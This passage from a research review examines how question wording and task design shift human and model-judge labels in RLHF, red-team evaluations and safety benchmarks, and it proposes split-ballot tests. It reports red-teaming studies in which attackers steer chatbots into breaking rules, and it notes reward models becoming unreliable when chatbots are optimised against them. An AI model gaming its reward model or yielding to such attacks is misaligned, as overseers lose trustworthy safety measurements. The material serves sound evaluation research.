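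Their analysis varies the wording of the item but keeps the question and instructions the same. It suggests that a reward model could learn annotators' reactions to technical vocabulary as if these were judgments of harm. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer rewrites the instructions. One example in the survey did change the question from how much people "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it, but the reported framing results cover only the harm prompts.

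### What developers ask annotators to choose

Developers' instructions to annotators differ widely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preferences from annotators, who talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest reply in ordinary conversations, but the more harmful one in red-team conversations, where they tried to provoke the model into causing harm. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

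Reward models trained mainly on judgments of which response was more helpful did much worse than chance at predicting judgments of harm, and vice versa. Raters favor a thorough answer to a dangerous request when asked about help but not when asked about harm, so a model that has learned one rule will systematically get the other wrong. This result can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the two sets of conversations also covered different subjects. Reward models trained on both sets learned to handle both.

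When annotators chose the more harmful reply, the conversation continued from that reply, so red-team conversations moved towards worse behaviour. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have annotators mostly choose the better reply. They didn't compare the two questions on the same replies. Both questions should logically give the same ranking, but the old experiments on forbidding and not allowing are a reason to test whether they do. When both replies are harmless, annotators asked for the "more harmful" one have to search for a fault. Anthropic reduced this problem by discarding comparisons in which annotators expressed only the weakest preference.

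OpenAI gave annotators less freedom for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences", because they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases. The researchers also selected annotators using agreement with their own judgments, with a soft threshold of 75%. This is close to the prescriptive approach described earlier, while Anthropic's was closer to the descriptive one, so the two datasets record different things even where both are called human preferences.

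In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank every pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Before ranking, annotators checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer would rank higher on helpfulness and a refusal higher on harmlessness.

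The researchers also had annotators give a single overall preference between replies from the first round of training. Annotators agreed on 61.65% of these choices, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. In quality checks, the share of labels that researchers approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%. An overall question leaves each annotator to decide how much weight to give harm, so annotators may disagree even when they see the same benefits and dangers.

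Separating the questions brings back sensitivity to shifts that affect every reply equally, which cancel out in pure comparisons. *Safe RLHF* trains a second model, called a cost model, to predict harm from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels fix a zero point, and any reply with a cost above it counts as unsafe. A stricter definition of harm that raised every cost by 0.4 would leave the rankings unchanged, but would move a reply from −0.2 to 0.2. The predicted chance of an "unsafe" label would rise from 45% to 55%, and training would start to penalise the reply.

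Instructions can also give a familiar word an unusual meaning. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers requests that include images, annotators had to score a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offered a useful next step or tried to reduce the harm, and to reserve scores of 2 and 3 for detailed, well-reasoned explanations. A plain refusal of the chilli request would get 0 even though it could hurt nobody. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to favour replies that include explanations, and someone who knew only the label "harmlessness" could misunderstand what the model had learned.

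### Changing only the question

In these projects, the replies, annotators and training methods differed along with the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the question alone, but in a simple driving game. Participants learned that a vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Each of three groups, with nine people in each, saw a different question:

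| Question | What it was meant to encourage |
|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Neutral comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Counting the points earned along the path |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Judging how close the moves were to the best available |

Judging by immediate outcomes and judging by decision-making can lead to different choices when one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal and the other drives straight towards it. Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices fit the points earned significantly better than the neutral question did. The effect was small, and the test compared individual choices instead of the nine people, so it may overstate how certain the result is. Asking about decision-making moved choices in the intended direction, but not significantly.

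The researchers used each group's choices to learn a reward function, the game's equivalent of a reward model. When the learning method assumed the criterion that a reworded question encouraged, choices from that question led to near-optimal driving more often than choices from the neutral question. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a significance test.

Changing the wording did not always have the intended effect. Ten people per group answered questions about a second version of the game, in which tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. Neither new wording significantly affected the criterion it targeted. But asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, significantly shifted choices towards good decision-making instead.

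Teaching participants a criterion had stronger effects in the original game than rewording the question, much as detailed guidelines changed hate-speech labels more than a short definition did. But although people taught to count points followed that rule more closely than the control group, the reward function learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the true rewards from that kind of preference.

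None of these tasks involved harm. Participants knew the point values in advance, but no such list exists for the chilli reply. The researchers note that most chatbot training compares single replies, where the criteria they studied largely coincide. Their experiments are good evidence that the question people are asked can affect what an algorithm learns from them, even when they have the same information about what is valuable. But the experiments can't show how large the effect would be for safety preferences.

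### From the reward model to the chatbot

A small shift in preference labels can cause a large shift in a chatbot's behavior. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the steps for annotators under stress, but the same math applies to framing effects. Suppose 20% of the labels come from stressed annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely than other annotators to choose a certain kind of reply. The share of all labels favoring that kind of reply then rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward between that kind of reply and the alternative.

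If annotators who work together make similar judgments, they provide less information than the same number of people judging independently. Statisticians measure this with the *design effect*, the variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. This makes the three-point shift harder to measure but does not reduce its size.

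The next step is training the chatbot. Developers usually reward high-scoring replies but penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With ideal training, the probability of a reply becomes:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the chilli example, suppose the chatbot only ever gives the two replies, and initially gives them equally often. With λ at 1, training reproduces the annotators' choices, and the share of chilli replies is 60% under the original question and 40% under the question that lowers A. With λ at 0.1, the shares are 98% and 2%, so a change of mind by one annotator in five would almost completely reverse the chatbot's behaviour.

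Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. A reward model also has to apply what it learns to new replies. A frame that affected only judgments about chilli sandwiches would probably make little difference, but one that made annotators dislike all jokes about revenge could affect many conversations. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted people's choices fairly accurately, but became unreliable when training pushed the chatbot towards much higher scores. Testing a reward model on preferences held back from training wouldn't necessarily reveal a framing effect. If the annotators who gave those preferences saw the same question, a reward model that has learned the question's bias will appear more accurate.

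Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that annotators under stress favour replies that validate a user's feelings immediately and delay giving advice, but they provide no data on whether stress changes annotators' preferences. They propose an audit that would look for this style in chatbots' replies, and a pilot study to test whether their measures of it are reliable. The pilot would compare three versions of one open model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts. GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated comparisons used in that model's preference training, so even a positive result would show only that the measures detect a difference in style. The authors say that establishing stress as the cause would require data on raters or controlled experiments.

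No published study appears to have changed only the framing of a harm question and measured the effect on a trained language model. Kern and colleagues measured how five layouts affected small classifiers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how different questions affected behaviour in a game. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that a chatbot trained on both of Anthropic's sets of preferences was significantly more harmless than one trained on the helpfulness set alone. The first chatbot's training data also included an added dataset of red-team conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question's framing.

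The closest test is the relabelling experiment in *Safe RLHF*, which collected overall preferences for the first-round replies and trained a chatbot on them by the conventional method. This chatbot became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the chatbot trained on separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The replies came from the same round, but both the question and the training method changed. The conventional method used a single reward, while *Safe RLHF* used a reward model, a cost model and a penalty that grew when replies were too harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found an advantage for separate judgments, but it changed the question and the training method together too. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to ask it in two ways about the same pairs of replies and train on each set of answers in the same way.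 They would also need to repeat the training with each set to see how much two chatbots differ when the question stays the same.

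## Effects on red-team labels and safety benchmarks

Developers also use harm judgments to measure how safe a finished chatbot is. In red teaming, people try to provoke a model into producing harmful output, and someone rates how harmful the output of each attempt was. This rating is called a red-team label. Safety benchmarks give several models the same fixed set of requests and compare the shares of replies labelled harmful. A framing effect in these labels changes how safe a chatbot appears, even if its behaviour stays the same.

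### Attackers as annotators

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowd workers. The instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly". After each conversation, workers rated from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. As with Anthropic's other preference data, they decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Ratings clustered at 0 and 4, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

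Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If chance agreement was the same with and without the attacker, kappa between an attacker and a reviewer would be about 0.43. So attackers seem to judge somewhat differently from people who only read the conversation, though kappa doesn't show which group is stricter. The reviewers shared a chat channel where they could discuss examples, which may have brought their standards closer.

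Glaese and colleagues asked attackers to make the Sparrow chatbot break one rule at a time, such as "Do not offer financial advice". The attackers then rated only whether it had broken that rule, on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", and the researchers discarded "unsure" answers. The study's main safety result, that Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations, therefore depends on the attackers' own labels.

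Glaese and colleagues also compared specific rules with a general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 attack conversations and had other people judge them against both kinds of rule, with two raters for each rule. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific rules. The confidence intervals don't overlap (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59). Part of the gap may come from what the specific rules covered, since they included a ban on pretending to have a body, which is easy to check. Agreement was low for subtler rules, such as the one on microaggressions.

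Specific rules also affect what attackers look for. Attackers who saw the rule on financial advice were much more likely to find a violation of it than attackers who saw the general rule, even though the general instructions listed every specific rule as an example. But in at least 19 conversations, attackers who saw the general rule found harms that no specific rule covered. A project that tests only one rule at a time can therefore get more consistent labels but miss harms that nobody wrote a rule for.

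### Knowing that it was an attack

An attacker who has spent ten minutes steering a chatbot towards revenge may count the chilli sandwich reply as a success, while one who hoped for a recipe for explosives may call it a failure. A reviewer who took no part in the attack has less reason to do either, but may still be suspicious of an innocent reply to a hostile request. These are inferences from how people judge other things. No published experiment appears to have tested whether annotators judge the same exchange differently when told that the user was attacking the model, or compared attackers with otherwise similar reviewers.

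The best available evidence is observational. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* analysed the DICES conversations, in which many users tried to provoke the chatbot. Annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last response. The researchers fitted simple rules to each annotator's labels and compared these rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators consistently marked conversations unsafe when the user had behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot had responded safely.

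The researchers treat this as a misunderstanding of the task, but the annotators could also be applying a stricter standard to replies to hostile users. In the same analysis, some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. A friendly question about the user's plans is harmless after "I'm baking a cake" but more worrying after "I'm getting back at my flatmate". To separate these explanations, researchers would need ratings of the same reply after a hostile message and after a harmless one.

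Hiding the user's message doesn't solve the problem. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI moderation tool that scored replies without the request. The tool flagged 34 replies from one model that a human annotator had not counted as harmful. Of these, 32 appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the tool seems to have reacted to the mention of a bomb.

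The wording of a red-team task can also suggest an answer. Sparrow's attackers read that the researchers were "concerned" and that "sometimes Sparrow breaks the rule". *STAR* (2024), a method for red teaming, asked annotators to explain their decisions, and an optional note told them to say "why the chatbot broke a rule". An annotator who had found no violation might wonder whether they had missed one. Either project's wording could produce a demand effect, but neither project tested for one, and experiments on other tasks have found little sign that such hints change answers.

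Differences between annotators may matter more than these hints. In *STAR*, annotators who belonged to the group concerned said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50% of dialogues, compared with 40% for other annotators. For the stereotypes rule, the difference (44% compared with 41%) was not significant. A change in who labels the attacks could therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

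### Could a safer model look no safer?

If people widen a category when clear examples become rare, annotators might judge a safer chatbot by a stricter standard. Suppose 30% of an old chatbot's replies are clearly harmful and 20% are borderline. Annotators flag all the clear cases and a quarter of the borderline ones, or 35% of all replies. Only 10% of a new chatbot's replies are clearly harmful, but 35% are borderline because it often hedges or half-refuses. By the old standard, annotators would flag about 19% of its replies. If they now flag 70% of the borderline ones, the total rises to 34.5%, and the new chatbot looks no safer than the old one.

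The scores would hide the whole improvement only if annotators' standards changed a lot and borderline replies also became more common. If only 20% of the new chatbot's replies were borderline, it would score 30% even if annotators flagged all of them.

Anthropic tested chatbots of three sizes. Among those trained with human feedback, larger models got better harmlessness scores from a reward model trained on workers' choices, but the attackers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size. Attackers facing a safer chatbot may have counted milder replies as successes.

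But a simpler explanation for the mismatch is that Anthropic had trained these chatbots to get high scores from the reward model, which makes a rising score weak evidence that they had become safer. The attackers also did report less success against one safety measure, in which the system generated 16 replies and showed them only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues think this may be because those replies tended to be evasive. So the data neither show that attackers widened their idea of harm nor rule it out.

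The error can also go the other way. People who get feedback on their answers tend to miss rare cases more often, which would make a safer chatbot look even safer than it is. Epping and colleagues found that the mix of cases annotators see also affects their judgments, and people who label red-team transcripts all day see far more harmful replies than ordinary users do.

### When a score or a ranking can be trusted

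Published benchmark scores often come with a margin of error that covers only the choice of items. For 3,000 replies, of which annotators call 30% harmful, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 3,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, changing only the layout of the labeling form moved the share of hate-speech labels on tweets by 6.7 points. That is about four times the 1.6-point margin of error for a score based on 3,000 replies. Testing 12,000 replies would halve the margin to 0.8 points but would not change the layout's effect. If two models were scored on separate sets of 3,000 replies, the margin for the difference between their scores would be about 2.3 points, so a 6.7-point gap would look conclusive even if it came entirely from the form. The shift would probably be smaller on a benchmark with clearer cases than those tweets.

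A ranking of models can survive a shift that makes every score wrong. In this invented example, each model gives 100 replies:

| Instrument | Model A, harmful | Model B, harmful | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient for both | 10% | 18% | A |
| Strict for both, adding 10 points to each | 20% | 28% | A |
| Strict for A, lenient for B | 20% | 18% | B |
| Strict for both, but A has more borderline replies | 25% | 20% | B |

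The third row shows what can happen when someone compares scores from two papers that used different instruments. The problem in the last row is harder to spot because both models are scored with the same instrument. Suppose 15 of A's replies and two of B's fall just below the cut-off. If a stricter question raises the judged harm of every reply by the same small amount, all 17 cross the cut-off and the ranking reverses. The ranking is safe only if the two percentages shift equally, which an equal shift in judged harm doesn't guarantee. Both rankings are correct in this case, because A gives fewer seriously harmful replies and B gives fewer that are at least mildly harmful.

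The same judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected score in terms of the true share of harmful replies, α:

expected score = (share of harmful replies caught) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the replies from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. But it labels 46% of the first system's replies harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a real case in which two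 judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error with other models.

Wan and colleagues found that two automatic evaluators ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. They collected 520 replies from each of two Llama models under the same kind of attack, and one researcher labelled all 1,040.

| Evaluator | Llama 2, harmful | Llama 3, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
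| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the human had labelled harmful, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool's higher figure for Llama 3 came mainly from the refusals it flagged. Only the moderation tool's difference between the two models was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The other six evaluators put the models within one point of each other. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, so the conflict came from the remaining 112. One person produced all the human labels, so they are a useful reference but not enough to establish which model was safer.

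Even identical labels can give different scores if researchers count them differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method got 392 replies to each request and succeeded if the best one counted as harmful, while the other got one reply per request. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

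### What benchmarks publish about their labels

To tell whether two scores are comparable, a reader needs to know what the annotators or automatic judges were asked. Several test sets in recent use differ in how much of this they disclose:

| Test set | How replies get their labels | Published instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team attacks | Attackers rate their own success | Instructions and screens, with "harmful" left undefined |
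| AdvBench | In the original method, a reply counts as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase | The list of phrases |
| HarmBench | A classifier judges whether the reply carries out the request | The classifier's prompt |
| BeaverTails and WildGuardMix | Safe or unsafe, with human-annotated reference labels | No detailed annotation guidelines |

The last row relies on *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which used both datasets in 2026. Annotators may have had guidelines even where none are available, but outsiders can't tell what "unsafe" meant without seeing them. When five language models labelled part of BeaverTails, the labels from each pair of models differed on 10–20% of items. The researchers conclude that a new group of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels. That range is a guess based on models, though the researchers cite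 work suggesting that people disagree more than models do on safety tasks.

A published instrument can still be a poor measure of harm. The chilli reply contains no refusal, so a list of refusal phrases would count it as harmful. The result from HarmBench's classifier would depend on whether the reply was a clear case of what the user had requested. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the user requested from whether the output could hurt anyone, two questions that such instruments mix together. Their own written criterion treats these questions differently depending on the subject. For weapons or hacking, a reply counts as harmful if it offers steps, even ones that wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, it must plausibly be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count.

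A benchmark can also label a request as harmful on doubtful grounds, before any model replies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" requests that included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

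Papers that use these test sets often don't define harm themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, found through a search in June 2025. Twenty-three gave no definition of harmfulness, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the judge model. Only five developed their own. The review covers major conferences, so it provides little evidence about companies' internal tests.

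### Language models as judges

Of the same 76 papers, 35 used a language model as a judge and only 13 used human annotators. A model judge doesn't get tired or upset, and it can rate thousands of replies overnight. But like a human annotator, it works from instructions, which are in its prompt. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o four judge prompts from earlier papers and found kappas of 0.65 to 0.81 with their human labels. The highest came from a prompt that asked for a yes or no and stated criteria for harm, but the prompts differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature helped. With one of the prompts, which used a scale from 1 to 5, 4.6% of replies counted as harmful if the cut-off was 3, and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

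Reiter and colleagues isolated such features. They had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the layout experiment for offensive language and hate speech. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, three versions of Llama and two of Mistral. The definitions stayed the same while the researchers varied three features of the task:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Questions | Separate; together with offensive language first; together with hate speech first |
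| Presentation | One tweet at a time; six at a time |
| Confidence | Label only; label with a confidence score from 0% to 100% |

Combining these versions gives 12 task designs. Each model went through every design three times, which produced almost 756,000 labels for each question.

The median kappa was 0.91 across repeated runs of one design and 0.76 across designs. Agreement with the human majority was lower, at 0.54. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was erratic even across repeated runs of the same design, but excluding it raises the first two medians only to 0.92 and 0.78. A developer who reruns one prompt and gets the same answers knows that the judge is repeatable, but not how much its answers depend on the prompt.

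The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Reiter and colleagues calculated how much each source of variation adds to the design effect and, in percentage points, to the 95% margin of error.

| Sources included | Offensive language: margin | Design effect | Hate speech: margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | 1 | ±1.7 | 1 |
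| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 | 1.2 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| Also task design | ±11.1 | 57.7 | ±11.4 | 45.5 |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 | 76.7 | ±17.7 | 110.6 |

A design effect of 110.6 means that an estimate from 3,000 tweets is about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 27 would be if the design and model made no difference. Labelling more tweets with the same prompt would hardly reduce the uncertainty, since almost none of it comes from the sample.

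### Are models more sensitive than people?

The design effects were 13 to 15 for the five layouts that people used, compared with 76.7 and 110.6 for the models. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models' figures include variation from the choice of model, which has no equivalent for people. The models were also asked for confidence scores, which people were not. The difference is exaggerated further for offensive language, where the models flagged nearly 80% of tweets and people flagged 52–59%. Sampling variance is smaller when labels are that lopsided, so the same shift in percentage points produces a larger design effect.

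Reiter and colleagues also report a closer comparison, limited to the six designs without confidence scores. For the models, the standard deviation caused by task design was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 across the human layouts. The models were therefore 1.4 and 1.9 times as sensitive to task design. This comparison is still rough because the models and the people were not given the same set of designs.

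The choice of model is still worth counting. About 180 people worked on each human layout, so strict and lenient annotators partly balanced each other. Using a single model judge is more like having one annotator label everything, because no other judge offsets its strictness or leniency. Averaged over all designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

Models and people can react differently to the same change. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. The tasks differed, though, because people could leave a label unticked while the models had to give an explicit answer for each. The human form also listed hate speech first, and the models' increase was only 1.1 points when that question came first. With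 offensive language first, the increase was more than six points for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, while three other models changed by 0.3 points or less. These results are good evidence that a test on people doesn't predict how a particular model will respond, but weaker evidence that models in general respond in the opposite way.

Other design choices also had uneven effects. Showing models six tweets at a time cut costs by about 76% and lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. The share fell by 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B and barely changed for GPT-5.4. Without Llama, the average drop was about 3.5 points. Asking for a confidence score, which was meant to help check the labels, raised the average share labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

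Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores can't replace a comparison of designs. Their figures support this for estimates of prevalence, since a score doesn't show how much the estimate would change between designs, and the scores fell when tweets came in batches. But the scores were fairly good at identifying tweets whose labels changed between designs. When one of these tweets was randomly paired with a tweet whose label stayed the same, it had the lower confidence 68% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and question. A project could reasonably use low confidence to choose items for human review.

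### Replacing annotators with a model judge

A model judge with a fixed prompt is best suited to comparing chatbots on the same requests, because a shift that affects all their scores equally does not change their ranking. The developer still has to check that the judge makes similar mistakes when scoring each chatbot. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that model judges can favour their own output, so the mistakes may not be similar if one of the chatbots is also the judge.

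A single judge is much less suitable for estimating how often a chatbot causes harm. A reported rate of 2% harmful replies depends on the judge and the prompt as well as the chatbot. Replacing people with a model partway through a series of tests is risky for the same reason. If last year's score came from annotators and this year's comes from a model, an apparent improvement may only mean that the new judge is more lenient. Checking that the model agrees with people on a sample removes this risk only if the sample is large enough to show a difference in the overall rate.

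The size of the problem for safety benchmarks is less certain. Reiter and colleagues studied short tweets, many chosen because people disagreed about them. Replies that give instructions for a crime may be easier to classify. GPT-5.4 had the highest average agreement across designs (0.84), so stronger judges may be less sensitive, but even its usual label changed between designs for about 14% of tweets. The study didn't include Claude or Gemini models. It also didn't vary the wording of the prompt, add different examples or let models reason before answering, and these changes could increase or reduce the variation. The researchers didn't train classifiers on the labels, so they don't know whether the differences would carry over to a trained model.

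## Measuring and reducing the effects

A developer who suspects that the way a question is asked is shifting the labels can randomly divide people between different versions of it and compare their answers. Survey researchers call this a *split-ballot test*. Because the groups are random, a consistent difference between them must come from the versions. Kern and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared the five layouts.

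### Running a split-ballot test

Suppose a project wants to know whether "Is this reply harmful?" gets different labels from "Could this reply hurt someone?" It could proceed like this:

1. Choose versions that the project would be willing to use. A shift caused by a loaded question that nobody would ask is no evidence about real labels. Changing one feature at a time makes it possible to tell what caused a shift.
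2. Use the same items in every version. Choosing items that people disagree about, as Kern and colleagues did, makes a shift easier to find, but also larger than it would be in ordinary data. A project that wants to know the size of the shift in its own dataset needs a random sample from it.
3. Assign annotators at random and run all the versions at the same time. Check that the groups are similar, as Kern and colleagues did for demographics, and count how many people quit each version.
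4. Compare the share of harmful labels, then compare the labels item by item. Two groups will disagree about some items even if they see identical versions, so it helps to give a third group a copy of the first version. Disagreement between the first and third groups is the baseline.
5. Test whether the shift is larger for some kinds of item or some groups of annotators, and choose these before looking at the labels.

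The same test works for model judges. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two defensible task designs with the same model and items, and repeating the comparison for every model under consideration. Comparing two designs can reveal a shift in the labels, but not how far they would move across all reasonable designs.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose annotators call 30% of replies harmful under the first version, and the project wants to detect a shift of five percentage points. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the shift if it exists), each version needs:

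n = 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,320 ratings

This calculation assumes that every rating is independent. But a strict annotator is strict about many replies, so 50 ratings from one person give less information than 50 ratings from 50 people. With 50 ratings per annotator and a correlation of 0.05 between any two ratings by the same person, the design effect is 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45. The project then needs about 4,540 ratings per version, from 91 annotators.

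| Ratings per annotator | Design effect | Ratings per version | Annotators per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,910 | 191 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 2,570 | 129 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 4,540 | 91 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 14,420 | 73 |

The project needs at least about 66 annotators per version (1,320 × 0.05), however many replies each person rates. This assumes a correlation of 0.05, which a pilot could check. If the correlation were 0.10 and each person rated 50 replies, the project would need 156 annotators per version instead of 91.

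By the same calculation, Kern and colleagues had enough annotators (about 180 per layout) to reliably detect shifts of about 3.5 points, but not one as small as the 1.4-point effect of question order.

If half of the annotators are under 40, detecting a five-point difference between the two age groups' shifts takes about four times as many annotators as detecting a five-point shift overall, or 364 per version. Each age group provides only half of the ratings, and the comparison combines the uncertainty of two shifts.

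Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models by resampling real human ratings. One dataset was Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, in which each person rated a batch of 20 comments. Comparing the models' accuracy seemed to need 500 ratings when the researchers ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they kept each batch together. The fivefold increase is approximate because they tried only a few totals, with none between 500 and 1,000. For some other measures, 1,000 was enough.

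### Keeping the items or the people the same

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that researchers who ignore variation among either people or items will too often report effects that don't hold up with new people or new items.

Using the same items in both versions removes one part of this variation. Suppose the share of annotators who call a reply harmful has a standard deviation of 35 points across replies. If each version had its own random set of 100 replies, the chance difference between the sets' averages would have a standard deviation of about five points, as large as the shift the project is meant to detect. If both versions use the same 100 replies, there is no such difference.

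The specific shift, the part of a version's effect that differs from reply to reply, doesn't cancel. If specific shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 100 replies has a standard error of two points, even with unlimited annotators. Detecting a five-point shift would then take at least 126 replies. This limit applies to conclusions about new replies, but not to a benchmark whose items never change.

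A project can also give the same people both versions, which cancels differences in strictness, but they may remember their first answers or guess the purpose of the test. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), annotators scored the same items on different scales in sessions about a week or more apart, with a new random order each time. Alternatively, each person can rate half of the replies under one version and half under the other, with the halves swapped for other annotators. Nobody then sees a reply twice, but the first version may still influence how people answer the second.

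### Repeats, rewordings and random order

Three smaller checks can run inside an ordinary annotation task:

| Check | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same item again later | Answers that change by themselves | A framing effect that is the same both times |
| Show a reworded item or question | A framing effect on those items | Whether the two wordings mean the same |
| Give each annotator a different random order | Effects of position and of the preceding item | Effects of the overall mix, which everyone shares |

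Annotators often change their answers when they label the same item again. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 annotators labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74% of the time, both overall and for offensive language. The researchers had picked items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so agreement would probably be higher for ordinary data. A search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves.

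Many of those 56 papers repeated items within a single session, when annotators may remember their earlier answers. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), people rated the same words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale. They changed 37% of their ratings, and changes were more common after longer gaps.

*Consistency is Key* also tested whether repeat labels could separate ambiguous items, on which people change their answers, from subjective ones, on which people disagree but each answer consistently. Two researchers sorted the items by reading them, and their categories did not match the measured consistency. The two had also agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language), so the mismatch may be due to their sorting. For now, a low repeat score indicates that an item's labels are unstable, but not why.

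Repeating a question with the same wording also provides a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording it. If 26% of labels change when the wording stays the same and 30% change when the wording is different, the new wording accounts for only about four percentage points. Without the baseline, the whole 30% would look like a framing effect. People who wrote neither version should check whether the two mean the same thing.

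Showing items in a random order for each annotator keeps contrast between neighbouring items from biasing everyone's ratings in the same direction. It also lets researchers estimate how much a severe item lowers the next rating. A project would have to vary the share of harmful items between annotators to find out whether a high share changes people's standards.

### Asking for comparisons

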